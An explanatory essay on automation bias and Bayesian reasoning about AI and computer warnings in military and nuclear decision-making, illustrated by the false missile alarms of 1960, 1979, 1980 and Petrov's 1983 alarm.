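# How military officers and analysts should weigh AI advice, and what this means for nuclear crises

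## AI advice and the people who receive it

Armed forces collect more data than their staffs can read, and they increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort it. Most AI software today learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its output may be a report that a missile has left its silo, an estimate that a neighbouring army is about to attack, or a list of targets with a suggested weapon for each. These are all examples of AI advice, which is any output of an AI system that a person may use in a decision. The software that produces it is a decision-support system, which analyses data and offers conclusions or options that a person may accept or reject.

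An officer or analyst who receives AI advice can err by trusting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. In a nuclear crisis, either error can contribute to a miscalculation, meaning a decision to escalate or attack based on a false belief about what an opponent is doing or intends to do.

Officers who watched the warning computers of the Cold War faced the same difficulty as an analyst using AI today, although those computers ran on fixed rules and were not what we now call AI. The officers had to decide how far a machine's output should change their beliefs, with little time and no way to go and look.

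### Detection, assessment, recommendation

"They have launched a missile" is a detection, a claim about a physical event. Even this simplest kind of advice involves more than one judgement. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly censored 2011 manual from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. The manual splits missile warning into stages. A crew or a sensor first distinguishes an event from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Someone then uses the event's location and direction to judge whether it threatens American interests. The news goes to the command centres only after that judgement. Newer procedures may have replaced parts of the manual, though Hayes thinks the basic design still holds.

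"They are preparing to attack" is an assessment of intentions, which no sensor measures, so it can be wrong even when every detection behind it is right. For example, sensors may correctly detect tanks moving towards a border when the tanks are only there for an exercise. SCSP and CETaS (2025), an American and a British research group, studied how well current AI makes such assessments about geopolitical events, with the aim of warning governments of strategic surprise. These assessments are difficult because, as Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, software may be good at spotting launches and still lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat. That context includes an opponent's aims, its exercises and its usual way of fighting.

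The recommendation "strike now" combines a detection and an assessment with a judgement about which risks and deaths are worth accepting. A commander can believe the detection and the assessment and still reject the judgement.

Real products combine identifying targets with recommending how to strike them. The Pentagon's main AI platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), another component proposes which weapon to use on each target. An officer who replaces the suggested bomb with a smaller one has evaluated the recommendation but has not checked whether the object in the yellow box is labelled correctly.

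### A missile warning, minute by minute

Such judgements are hardest to make during a warning of nuclear attack. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, reconstructed how the American system would handle a Russian missile launch. The times below come from his *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the hot plume of the rocket and send the data to several warning centres at once |
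| 4 | Duty teams at STRATCOM and at NORAD, the US-Canadian aerospace defence command, must report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the response options, and recommends one |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight, and the teams confirm the attack |
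| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves their identity with a code, and the Pentagon's war room transmits the order |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |

The duty teams have about three minutes after the satellite data arrives to issue their confidence report, and the commanders above them have perhaps five more. The president alone decides. The Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that the advisers provide details and an assessment of the possible attack, a job that General John Hyten, a former STRATCOM commander, described as giving advice. Blair adds that the other senior officials on the line only listen unless the president asks for their views, and that some have failed to join in time in exercises and real events.

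Analysts disagree about how long the president has to decide. Blair's figures allow up to seven minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, assumes the same half-hour of flight but calculates two or three minutes at most. Part of the gap may depend on when the count begins. In Blair's own table, a president who waits for the radars could have to wait until minute 15, which would leave two minutes.

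The order of events matters as much as the total time. The commander's first recommendation arrives at minute 9 or 10, before the radar data, so it rests on one type of sensor. The United States looks for missiles with two physically different instruments, infrared satellites and radar, because either can give a false reading, but the radar data arrive when the president is already weighing options. Satellites did at least lengthen the warning time. The early radar network alone gave about fifteen minutes' notice of an attack, according to the National Security Archive.

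Some attacks would not start the chain. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the American coast would probably escape detection for their whole flight. A screen that shows no attack is also a form of advice to the officer watching it, and it may be wrong.

Under the manual that Hayes analyses, the people who run the sensors can adjust the trade-off between catching real events and issuing false reports, but the possibility of false reports "can never be eliminated". Commanders in a regional war, where missiles arrive within minutes, accept more false alarms in return for speed. Strategic warning, which reaches the president, has far stricter standards. In peacetime, crews who issue regional warnings must also take two separate actions to release a message, for instance by pressing the release button twice. In a crisis, when a false message would do most harm,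 a site commander may drop the second action. Hayes harshly criticises how often the manual requires "unambiguous" information, since real warning data are usually degraded in some way.

### Four outcomes, and two ways to be biased

The simplest case is a warning that an attack is under way. The warning is either right or wrong, and the recipient either follows it or rejects it.

| | Recipient follows the warning | Recipient rejects the warning |
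|---|---|---|
| **Warning is right** | The commander recognises a real attack | The commander disbelieves a real attack and reacts late or never |
| **Warning is wrong** | The commander responds to an attack that is not happening | The commander stops a false alarm |

A person who always follows the machine will never reject correct advice (the top right cell), but will follow wrong advice (the bottom left cell) every time the machine gives it. Always rejecting the machine's advice has the opposite effect. Neither habit requires any thought about the particular warning.

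Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a classic 1992 flight simulator experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which an automated checklist instructed pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. One quarter of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake, so the automated list tripled the rate of an error that people also make without automation. An error of omission would be a pilot on autopilot failing to notice a drift in altitude because no alert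 sounded, even though the altimeter was in plain view.

Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person never looks at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person sees it and defers to the machine anyway. A warning crew has the weak form if it reports high confidence without asking what the radars show. It has the strong form if it still reports high confidence after seeing empty radar screens at a time when they would show missiles if the attack were real. Requiring crews to check the radars would help with the weak form but not the strong one.

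Researchers disagree about what causes automation bias. Some think people use the machine to save mental effort, and others think people overrate what it can do. The evidence does not settle the question, and the answer may depend on how hard it is to find contrary evidence. There is firmer evidence that the bias tends to grow when a system recommends a specific action instead of only supporting analysis, which is a reason to worry more about "strike now" than about "they have launched a missile". There is also firmer evidence that experience does not reliably prevent the bias. Wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, and in a 1998 study experienced pilots made more errors of omission than novices.

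The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output even though it is accurate enough to use. People tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still does better than they do. A warning system that has to be sensitive will produce repeated false alarms, which can tempt its users to dismiss it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, trace misplaced trust to the user, the system's design and the organisation around it, and they also count bias against automation as a source of harm.

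Appropriate reliance lies between the two faults. It means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the available evidence allows. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction when nothing in the cockpit contradicts it is therefore unlucky, and Jovchevski and colleagues would not call this automation bias. Similarly, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov turned out to be right when he dismissed a missile alarm in 1983, but that alone does not show that he had good grounds for dismissing it.

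### How far an alarm should move a belief

Both faults are defined against what a machine's accuracy "warrants", so it helps to be able to work that out. Kahn and colleagues describe how nobody did so at the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system, which was not AI, showed money missing from branch after branch, and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted. Those in charge preferred to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that one program was faulty, and they had not asked how likely mass theft was before the computer reported it.

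Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, puts that question first. Its simplest form uses odds:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior is the probability one gives a claim before considering the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior is the probability one should give the claim after considering the evidence.

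Suppose a warning system signals a nuclear attack when, before the alarm, the chance of an attack was 1 in 10,000. The system detects 95% of attacks, and when there is no attack it raises a false alarm 1% of the time. These numbers are invented for illustration.

- The prior odds are 1 to 9,999.
- The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.01 = 95.
- The posterior odds are 95 to 9,999, which is a probability of 95 ÷ 10,094, or about 0.94%.

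So the chance that the attack is real is just under 1%. This is easier to see by counting cases. In a million such occasions there are 100 attacks, and the system catches 95 of them. It also gives false alarms on 1% of the 999,900 occasions without an attack, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real.

A system that "detects 95% of attacks" raises an alarm in 95% of attacks. This is easy to misread as a 95% chance that an alarm means an attack, but the actual chance here is a hundred times lower.

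In this example, the probability that an alarm is real depends much more on the false alarm rate and the prior than on the detection rate. Raising detection from 95% to 100% increases that probability only to 0.99%, while cutting false alarms from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 increases it to 49%. Raising the prior to 1 in 100, as an officer might in a grave crisis, also gives 49% with no change to the machine. If a second system of the same quality also raises an alarm, the likelihood ratios multiply, 95 × 95, and the probability is 47%. Two screens fed by the same broken sensor should count as one alarm, because multiplying the ratios is valid only if the second alarm is independent confirmation, meaning evidence for the same conclusion that shares neither the first source's data nor its way of failing.

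Even so, a 0.94% chance of nuclear attack is too high to ignore. It is about ninety times the chance a minute before the alarm. That justifies waking people up and urgently seeking other evidence, but it hardly justifies a launch.

The prior also depends on the exact claim. According to Hayes, the crews who run the infrared satellites from Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado typically detect six to twenty missiles in an uneventful shift, and on some days of recent wars hundreds have been fired. Because launches are so common, a satellite report can be excellent evidence that somebody has launched something but poor evidence that the United States is under nuclear attack.

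A fair objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows the real numbers. No country has suffered a nuclear missile attack, so the prior is a judgement, and two sensible officers could differ about it a hundredfold. Outsiders know little more about the sensors, since the ten measures for grading regional warning are blacked out in the copy of the manual that STRATCOM released. The rule cannot supply these inputs, but two people who disagree can use it to work out whether they disagree about the opponent or about the machine, which tells them what kind of evidence they need.

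### Where armed forces use AI in late 2026

Military intelligence and planning staff now use AI routinely, at least in the United States. About 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official's conference remarks reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Tom's Hardware put "active users" at just over 20,000 in March, so the two counts probably measure different things. The growth came with Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that campaign, or around 340 a day, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Staff can also use general-purpose models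 from OpenAI, xAI and Google on a Pentagon portal, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

Those figures measure the volume of advice, not its accuracy, and higher volume makes checking harder. The head of the agency that then oversaw Maven said in March that the system can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. One army corps reportedly uses about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people split the work of checking 1,000 recommendations an hour, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation, with no breaks.

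Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures used to warn and command nuclear forces. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) points out that automation and older kinds of AI have been part of it for decades. Modern machine learning is arriving more slowly there than in other military work. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and operations, though they gave cybersecurity as one area where work continues. However, Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) notes that there is no public knowledge of how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command and control.

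It is clearer where the use of AI advice is heading than where it stands now. STRATCOM told the Senate in 2025 that it will use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", which *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) takes as a sign of growing momentum. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but these promises still allow AI advice. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* (2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on the American policy at the White House, argues that people who read it as "no AI" have misunderstood it. McGuire thinks AI belongs throughout early warning and detection, and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president.

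The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026), which draws on contracts and commanders' statements, gives a more worrying account. It describes AI entering systems that try to predict a nuclear launch so that the military could disrupt it. This need not contradict Scharre and Depp, since much of this work would be done in intelligence, outside nuclear command and control proper. But it would produce the most dangerous kind of assessment, that an opponent is about to fire, before any missile is in the air for radar to detect.

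Agahi describes a modest project on warning itself, software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks by an object's speed, shape and altitude. Given the arithmetic above, this is the right part of the problem to work on. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes a more ambitious project. In September, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked companies for a system that would combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified reports into alerts with a confidence score, within five seconds and preferably two. The alerts could go to an analyst, to someone supervising an automated process, or directly to other machines.

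A five-second assessment would help a duty team that has three minutes, provided the team used the time it saved for checking. The score is more of a problem, because "95%" could mean either that the system catches 95% of attacks or that this alert has a 95% chance of being real. The second meaning depends on someone's prior estimate of how likely an attack is. Fusing the sensor reports into one score also hides the sources. In Blair's chain, the satellite and radar reports arrive separately, so a crew can notice if one is missing. With a single score, an officer cannot tell two sensors that agree from one that reports very high confidence, unless the display also shows the inputs separately.

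## Context as a check: the false missile alarms of 1960 and 1983

Twice in the Cold War, a new warning system reported a nuclear attack at its highest level of confidence, and the officers who received the report decided it was wrong. In October 1960, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting New York, and Soviet forces were very unlikely to attack America while he was there. In September 1983, the supposed American attack consisted of only five missiles. There is good evidence that the small number of missiles affected the 1983 decision, but much weaker evidence that Khrushchev's visit affected the 1960 one. Popular histories nevertheless credit both decisions to political common sense.

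### The Moon over Thule

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System was a chain of radars that the US Air Force ordered after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957. The first station, at Thule in north-west Greenland, began limited operation on 1 October 1960. Its four antennas, each about 120 metres wide, sent out two flat fans of radar beams at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. When a missile rose through the fans, the computer would use the missile's position, course and speed to work out where it came from and where it would land. A display at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado would then show the predicted impact area.

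On 5 October the Moon rose in front of the antennas. Ray's official air force account, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, records that it set off alarm level five, then the highest. A radar measures distance by the delay between a pulse and its echo. The Moon's echoes took more than two seconds to return, and by then the radar had sent out many more pulses, so the computer could mistake the echo of an old pulse for that of a recent one, reflected by an object a few thousand kilometres away. McManus (1996), a former Thule technician, recalls in the memoir *BMEWS* that the echoes swamped the computers and produced thousands of threat warnings, although their angles and speeds did not fit a real missile.

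Many accounts add that the computer reported an attack with 99.9% certainty. Wright (2015) gives this figure in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, but Ray does not, and neither does *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a once-secret history that Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues wrote for the Pentagon. If the computer did display such a number, nobody had the data to check it. The station had been running for less than a week and had no record of true and false alarms, so the figure could only have come from its designers' assumptions about what might cause an echo. The air force had told them to screen out meteors and atmospheric effects, but Wright points out that nobody had thought of the Moon.

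The station was also unfinished. Engineers still had to calibrate and test the equipment, and they were only beginning to build Thule's tracking radar, which was meant to reduce false alarms. Over the following months, passing vehicles, test equipment and satellites set off more false alarms.

According to both official histories, the officers disbelieved the alarm because the computer predicted no impact points. Wainstein and colleagues add that Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and long-range missiles, also treated it as false. The Moon also took an oddly long time, twenty minutes, to climb from the lower fan to the upper one. The system was designed to give as little as fifteen minutes' warning, so some real missiles would have landed by then.

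To notice that the impact points were missing, the officers had to know what else the computer would show in a real attack, but they didn't need to know anything about Soviet politics.

Accounts differ on how calm they were. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on their runways, while the National Security Archive says people quickly realized the report was false. McManus remembers hearing that NORAD locked the doors of its bunker in Cheyenne Mountain for several hours. But NORAD had not yet moved into the mountain, and Ray places the displays in a three-storey building at a nearby air base. Stories about the alarm clearly changed as people retold them, which is a reason to be careful with the best-known one.

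### Did anyone ask where Khrushchev was?

During the 1960 alarm, Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting. According to Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, already doubted the warning when he asked the intelligence chief where Khrushchev was, and he called off the alert when he heard the answer. The New Yorker's review of Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control*, reposted by the website Energy Skeptic, also says that officials took Khrushchev's visit into account, along with the fact that no missiles had landed.

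Some details in the Today I Found Out version are wrong or doubtful. It says that radar stations in Alaska and Yorkshire could not confirm the attack, but according to Ray neither was operating in 1960. It also says that Slemon found the number of missiles absurd because American intelligence knew of only four in the Soviet Union. Yet Ray reports an earlier intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union would be able to launch 100 by 1960. A Time review of a television re-creation of the alarm, published during Kennedy's presidency, put the number of objects on the screens at more than a hundred. An officer who believed the earlier estimate could have taken that for the entire Soviet force. The review mentions the missing impact points but not Khrushchev.

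Slemon may still have asked the question. The official histories give the alarm only a paragraph or so each, and an author summarising a radar fault could easily leave out a telephone conversation. The missing impact points almost certainly contributed to the judgement that the alarm was false. Khrushchev's visit may have reassured people who already doubted the alarm.

Khrushchev's visit to New York would have been reasonable to consider, because a government that plans a surprise attack is unlikely to leave its leader in the target country. The visit made a deliberate attack less probable, though not an accidental launch. But it was public knowledge before the alarm, so it belongs in the prior. An officer who had already set a low prior because Khrushchev was in New York should not lower the probability again when a colleague mentions the visit on the phone.

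### Serpukhov-15, 26 September 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on a twelve-hour night shift at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow for the Oko satellite system. Korducki (2025) explains in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* that the centre's computers analysed satellite data for signs of launches from American missile fields, to give Soviet leaders a few more minutes to decide how to react. Most of what the public knows about that night comes from interviews Petrov gave many years later.

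Shortly after midnight the alarm went off and the screen in front of Petrov turned bright red, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. The system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more in quick succession. In a 2015 interview with Time, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Petrov said that the system was supposed to rule out false alarms and that it reported these launches with "the highest degree of certainty".

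Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* says that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors. But Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) says that while one launch would not normally have gone further up the chain, a salvo of five triggered an automatic alert to the general staff before Petrov could judge whether it was real. He then had to telephone and say that it was false, while another officer on the line shouted at him to stay calm and do his job.

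Petrov's own words fit the Daily Kos version better, because he recalled how hard it was to pick up the phone and say the alarm was false. If that version is right, his superiors already had the machine's report, and Petrov was contradicting it with his own judgement rather than keeping it from them.

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* lists Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm. Mainly, he expected the United States to open a nuclear war with a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual.

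At first, the empty radar screens gave Petrov almost no evidence that the alarm was false, but they became strong evidence later. A ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so the screens would have been empty for the first few minutes even during a real attack. In Blair's timetable for the American system, the radars detect missiles ten to fifteen minutes after launch. Today I Found Out reports that Petrov waited up to forty minutes before he called off the alert, and that sunlight glinting off high clouds caused the alarm.

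### What "only five missiles" is worth

Bayes' rule can show how far the small number of missiles should have changed Petrov's mind. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

- The prior odds of an American attack are 1 to 1,000.
- The alarm has a likelihood ratio of 100.
- The report of only five missiles has a likelihood ratio of 0.04. Suppose that 2% of real attacks would appear on the screen as about five missiles, and that 50% of false alarms would. Then 2 ÷ 50 = 0.04. A ratio below 1 is evidence against an attack.

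The alarm raises the odds to 1/1,000 × 100 = 1/10, a probability of 9.1%. The number of missiles then lowers them to 1/10 × 0.04 = 1/250, a probability of 0.4%. That is still four times the probability before the alarm, but far lower than the alarm alone would suggest.

The next table changes one number at a time.

| What changes | Probability of attack after the alarm | Probability after also counting the missiles |
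|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1% | 0.4% |
| Prior odds of 1 to 100 | 50% | 3.8% |
| Prior odds of 1 to 10,000 | 1% | 0.04% |
| Alarm's likelihood ratio of 1,000 | 50% | 3.8% |
| Alarm's likelihood ratio of 10 | 1% | 0.04% |
| Likelihood ratio of 0.4 for "only five" | 9.1% | 3.8% |
| Likelihood ratio of 0.004 for "only five" | 9.1% | 0.04% |

The rule multiplies its three inputs, so a tenfold change in any one of them has the same effect on the final answer, and all three were open to dispute that night.

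A Soviet officer had reasons to choose a higher prior probability of attack. On 1 September Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, including a US congressman. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was known to fear an American first strike. This political context made the alarm more believable, and an officer who counts only the reassuring context will underestimate the danger.

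Petrov's distrust of the satellites lowers the alarm's likelihood ratio. An officer who believed the official claims for the system might have put the ratio at 1,000 or more. Someone who has already chosen a low ratio because the system is new should not count its newness again as a reason to doubt the attack.

The ratio of 0.04 assumes that half of false alarms show about five missiles. False alarms can also look much larger, as in 1960, when the Moon looked like a huge attack. If only 5% of false alarms showed about five missiles, the ratio would be 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, and the small number of missiles would be much weaker evidence that the alarm was false.

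Petrov was much less sure than the 0.4% in the example would suggest. He told Time that he had put the chances of a real attack at 50-50. That estimate does not require extreme assumptions. Prior odds of 1 to 100, multiplied by likelihood ratios of 1,000 for the alarm and 0.1 for the five missiles, give even odds. A sensible officer could accept the argument about the five missiles and still not know whether the attack was real.

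### Did Petrov save the world?

Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who call for a "human in the loop" on nuclear decisions are probably imagining someone like Petrov. The political scientist Nathan Orlando argues more strongly for human judgement in the journal *Survival*. According to a summary by the Russian-language outlet RTVI, he thinks Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if Petrov had reported the attack as real.

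"Almost certainly" is too strong. Petrov's job was to register enemy launches, and he had no power to order a Soviet one. That decision belonged to his superiors, who could have noticed that the system reported only five missiles and asked what the radars showed. But if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, they would have trusted it more and had less time to doubt it, and the BBC says that Soviet protocol was to retaliate. Petrov's call probably reduced the risk of war, but nobody can say by how much.

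Petrov could also have been wrong to think that five missiles were too few for a real attack. A country might begin with a small salvo against the enemy's leaders and command posts, then send the main attack. In 1995 Russian radar operators saw a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a single American missile. According to Today I Found Out, some Russians speculated that it carried a warhead meant to explode high in the atmosphere and knock out electronics before the main attack. On Petrov's screen, one missile had quickly become five, so more might have followed. Each minute without another launch strengthened the evidence that there were only five.

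A separate argument for waiting holds even if the odds of a real attack were 50-50. Five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Unless they had killed the leadership or cut its communications, the Soviet Union could have waited for radar to confirm or rule out an attack and still retaliated. If the system had reported a thousand missiles, a real attack would have been more likely and waiting more dangerous.

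### Evidence or a hunch?

Korducki says Petrov trusted his intuition, and Petrov did speak of "a funny feeling in my gut". He may have had the feeling first and found the reasons afterwards, as people often do, but his superiors could have checked only the reasons.

Correctly dismissing the alarms of 1960 and 1983 is weak evidence of good judgment. An officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right both times, and would have been wrong only in a real attack.

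Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm was better than that because it could also have supported the alarm. If the screen had shown five hundred missiles, the same reasoning about how a nuclear war would start would have made him take the alarm more seriously. His knowledge of nuclear strategy also came from outside the satellite system, so the sunlight on clouds that could create false launches on his screen could not change it.

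The count of five missiles came from the satellites, however, and a system that can report missiles that don't exist can also miscount them. Petrov's argument therefore relied partly on the system he doubted. The radars could provide fully separate evidence, but only after enough time had passed for real missiles to come into view.

A belief such as "the Americans would never attack us" is much less useful context. It may justify a low prior probability of attack, but it does not help an officer tell one alarm from another. Someone who relied on it alone would dismiss a warning of five missiles and a warning of five hundred with equal confidence.

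## Independent sensors as a check: the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980

Petrov had to wait for the Soviet radars for evidence from outside the satellite system. American officers who faced false alarms in November 1979 and June 1980 had outside evidence within a minute or two, because satellites and some radars sent data to their command posts without going through the computers that had gone wrong.

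### Two kinds of sensor, three kinds of conference

Four American command posts shared missile warnings: NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon's war room, and an alternate centre in Maryland. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the 1980 alarms, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes how the posts checked a warning.

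Engineers call the pairing of infrared satellites with radars dual phenomenology. Something that causes a false reading in one will seldom cause one in the other. Sunlight on a cloud, for example, can look like a missile to an infrared satellite, but a radar will not detect a missile there. According to Wainstein and colleagues, the Pentagon wanted the satellites partly because they could confirm or contradict the radars.

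The satellites and Pave Paws, a radar that watched for missiles from submarines, reported directly to all four posts. The other sensors, including the northern radar chain that had mistaken the Moon for an attack in 1960, reported only to NORAD. NORAD's computers analysed the data from all the sensors and sent the results to the other three posts. So an officer at SAC could see a submarine attack on two separate displays, but had only NORAD's version of the northern radars' data.

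If the data suggested a threat, the posts opened a conference call. There were three grades:

- In a missile display conference, the duty officers compared what they had. NORAD's command director contacted sensor sites around the world at the same time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.
- A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order first steps to protect American forces.
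- A missile attack conference brought in the president.

Hart and Goldwater published the counts.

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers therefore considered a possible threat to North America about every five days in 1979, and every two or three days in early 1980. This gave them plenty of practice at dismissing warnings, which could make them careless. The National Security Archive records that Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

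Computer faults caused two of the four threat assessment conferences. The other two show where comparing sensors helps less. On 3 October 1979, according to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), one of three radars on the West Coast reported with high confidence a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. William Odom was the military aide to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Two days later the cause was still unknown. Odom wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that a Soviet object falling from orbit now seemed less likely, and that the software should have recognised one anyway. A year later the senators nevertheless blamed a falling rocket body.

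In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four real submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during training. According to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, the first estimate of where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Even if all the sensors had given matching data about the launch, that would not necessarily have shown whether it was a threat.

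### November 1979: an exercise on the live screens

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the warning screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. NORAD was using the simulation to test its new computer system, which also handled real warnings.

In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded an account of the incident that Harold Brown, the defense secretary, sent to President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching. The staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false, so they began the usual alerts and checks, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within sixty seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the direct sensor data did not match the display. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars were working and showed no missiles. The conference declared the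 attack false in less than six minutes.

A National Security Archive headline gives a more alarming version, in which NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. The two accounts cannot both be right. Brown was defending his own department's system to the president, which is a reason to be cautious about his account. NORAD officers did tell Senator Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start, but they also had reputations to protect.

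Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, and so did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that the crews of Minuteman nuclear missiles received a preliminary warning, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. The crews may have received a warning without an order to raise their alert level.

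After four months of tests, NORAD's commander told the Air Force's chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger 1980). Newspapers, however, reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape.

Checking whether the attack looked plausible would have helped little that day, because its designers had meant it to look real. In 1960, the lack of impact points had shown that the apparent attack was the Moon. A good exercise includes impact points, but it could not make a satellite detect a rocket plume.

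### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to show that the lines were working. The message had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980 a chip in a communications device began to fail, and the device randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

The first sign came on 28 May, when a display at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, but nobody ordered an alert. The next failure began on 3 June at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time. The timeline below comes from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report from Brown to Carter.

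| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the northern radars |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer opens a missile display conference |
| Soon after | 220 land-based missiles appear, all of which have supposedly landed already. The officer upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference |
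| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC telephoned NORAD when the first missiles appeared, and NORAD had none on its screens. NORAD's own display received data by a different route, so it never showed the false numbers. Hart and Goldwater report that the officers disbelieved the attack because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern an attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers.

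According to *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), the right people recognised the error within two or three minutes. The rest of the half hour went mostly on finding out where the numbers came from. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no attack. But such a conference also set off precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. The president's airborne command post taxied into position and waited, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated.

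In a well-known account, Robert Gates, later CIA director, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning in November 1979 with news of 250 missiles, then 2,200, and that Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom reported a false alarm. The story may belong instead to the June alarm, which began shortly before three and produced missile counts full of twos. Odom also listened to the conference call that night. Gates may have combined the two alarms.

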